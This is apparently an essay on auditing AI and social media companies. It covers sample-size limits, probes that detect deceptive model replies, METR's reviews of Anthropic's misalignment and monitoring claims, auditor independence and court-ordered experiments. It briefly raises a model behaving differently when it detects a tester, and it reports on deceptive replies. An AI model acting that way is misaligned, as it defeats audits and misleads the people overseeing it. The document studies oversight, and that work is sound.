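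Sample size also limits what an auditor can verify. If raters read 10,000 conversations and find no reply that encourages self-harm, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A company with 10 million such conversations a week could still have up to about 3,000 harmful replies a week. This upper bound applies only to conversations like those in the sample, so it is weak evidence about a new model or a new kind of user.

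Seth and Sankarapu want auditors to look inside models too. They cite research in which software that reads a model's internal activity caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies and wrongly flagged only 1% of honest ones. Outside auditors don't usually get the access this requires, and Seth and Sankarapu concede that the methods are not yet mature enough to be conclusive. An auditor wouldn't need to look inside the model to check the 40% claim, unless they suspected that it behaves differently when it detects a tester. Using real teenagers' conversations is the best safeguard against that problem, because the company collected them before any audit began.

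### What METR learned from a private report

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models and shows outside reviewers a fuller version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed for METR Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. They thought Anthropic was probably right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do that much damage. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

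The private version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read only the public version could have reached the same verdict of low risk while relying too much on the monitoring. Similarly, an auditor might confirm the 40% but find, on reading the conversations, that the remaining harmful replies are the most dangerous ones.

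This review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on the internal report. Anthropic had the right to redact their review or stop its publication but did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

METR's next assessment examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Although METR had much better access than before, the public saw much less of the evidence. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material.

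The private report was also less reassuring than the public one. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the figure just below 2 and said it might plausibly be higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was accurate, but "about 2" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the company might already have crossed its own early warning threshold.

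None of these reviews examined an A/B test, but they suggest that an auditor's report should state whether its conclusion rests on evidence the company removed. Otherwise, readers can't tell which findings they can check and which they have to take on trust.

### Who pays the auditor?

If the company pays for the audit, the fee should not depend on the verdict. Brundage and colleagues consider that rule necessary but insufficient, because an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. They also recommend that lead auditors own no shares in the company, that audit firms keep consulting separate from auditing, and that people wait before moving between an audit firm and a company it audits. Other industries often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. That limit would be hard to follow in AI, which has only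 a few large companies to audit. The stakes are greater at the two highest levels of assurance, and from the third level up, someone other than the audited company would have to pay.

An auditor can have ties to a company other than money. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team's six members have company laptops and desks, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic gave up its right to veto what the team publishes, but it can still require redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model designs. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

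SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had argued a month earlier that such an arrangement could not work, because METR had too few staff and Anthropic could take away any authority it had. Gyges also cited METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

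The objection about authority is stronger, since a bank can't send its government inspectors home. METR's record suggests that the friendships have not made it timid. For example, METR (2026) concluded in May that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. But readers can see only the criticisms METR made, not any it softened or left out. An official body that inspects auditors, like the one the United States set up for financial auditors after the Enron scandal, could look for those.

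### Experiments under a court's supervision

A court could give an auditor powers that no company would grant voluntarily. Dozens of lawsuits accuse social media companies of harming children, and some may end in a settlement or a ruling against the company. Lubin and colleagues, two of whom wrote the 2023 proposal to show companies' experiment results to regulators, describe what a judge could then order.

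The company would have to keep a "universal holdout", a group of users who receive no product updates for a period such as six or twelve months. This would show whether the changes made in that period had, together, made the product safer or more harmful. The company would also have to measure harm in its experiments, keep an inventory of them with their results, and disclose the goals it set for its product teams.

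Court-appointed experts would oversee this and report to the judge. They could inspect individual users' data on the company's systems to check the results, but would publish only totals. Results for the heaviest users, such as the top 1%, would appear separately.

The experts would also survey young people directly, over several years and across several platforms, using some of the questions from the company's own surveys. If the company reported that bullying had halved and the outside survey found no change, the experts would know that one of the measurements was wrong. An audit that relies mostly on company records lacks this check, which doesn't need the company's cooperation.

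The universal holdout raises the same ethical problem as TikTok's. Lubin and colleagues would exempt any change that it would be unethical to withhold. The exemption would protect people in the holdout, but it would probably cover the most important safety features, so the experiment could not measure their effects. Users would not give individual consent to the experiments inside the platform. Lubin and colleagues justify this by pointing out that companies already run such experiments all the time.

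Courts also make mistakes when they design remedies. Critics of the 1990s settlement with American tobacco companies say it did too little to reduce smoking, and some blame a settlement with opioid distributors for making it harder to get medicines that treat addiction. Lubin and colleagues want to work out the details of a remedy before a judge has to improvise them. Three of them disclose that they were advising an attorney general in social media litigation, which gives them an interest in the outcome.
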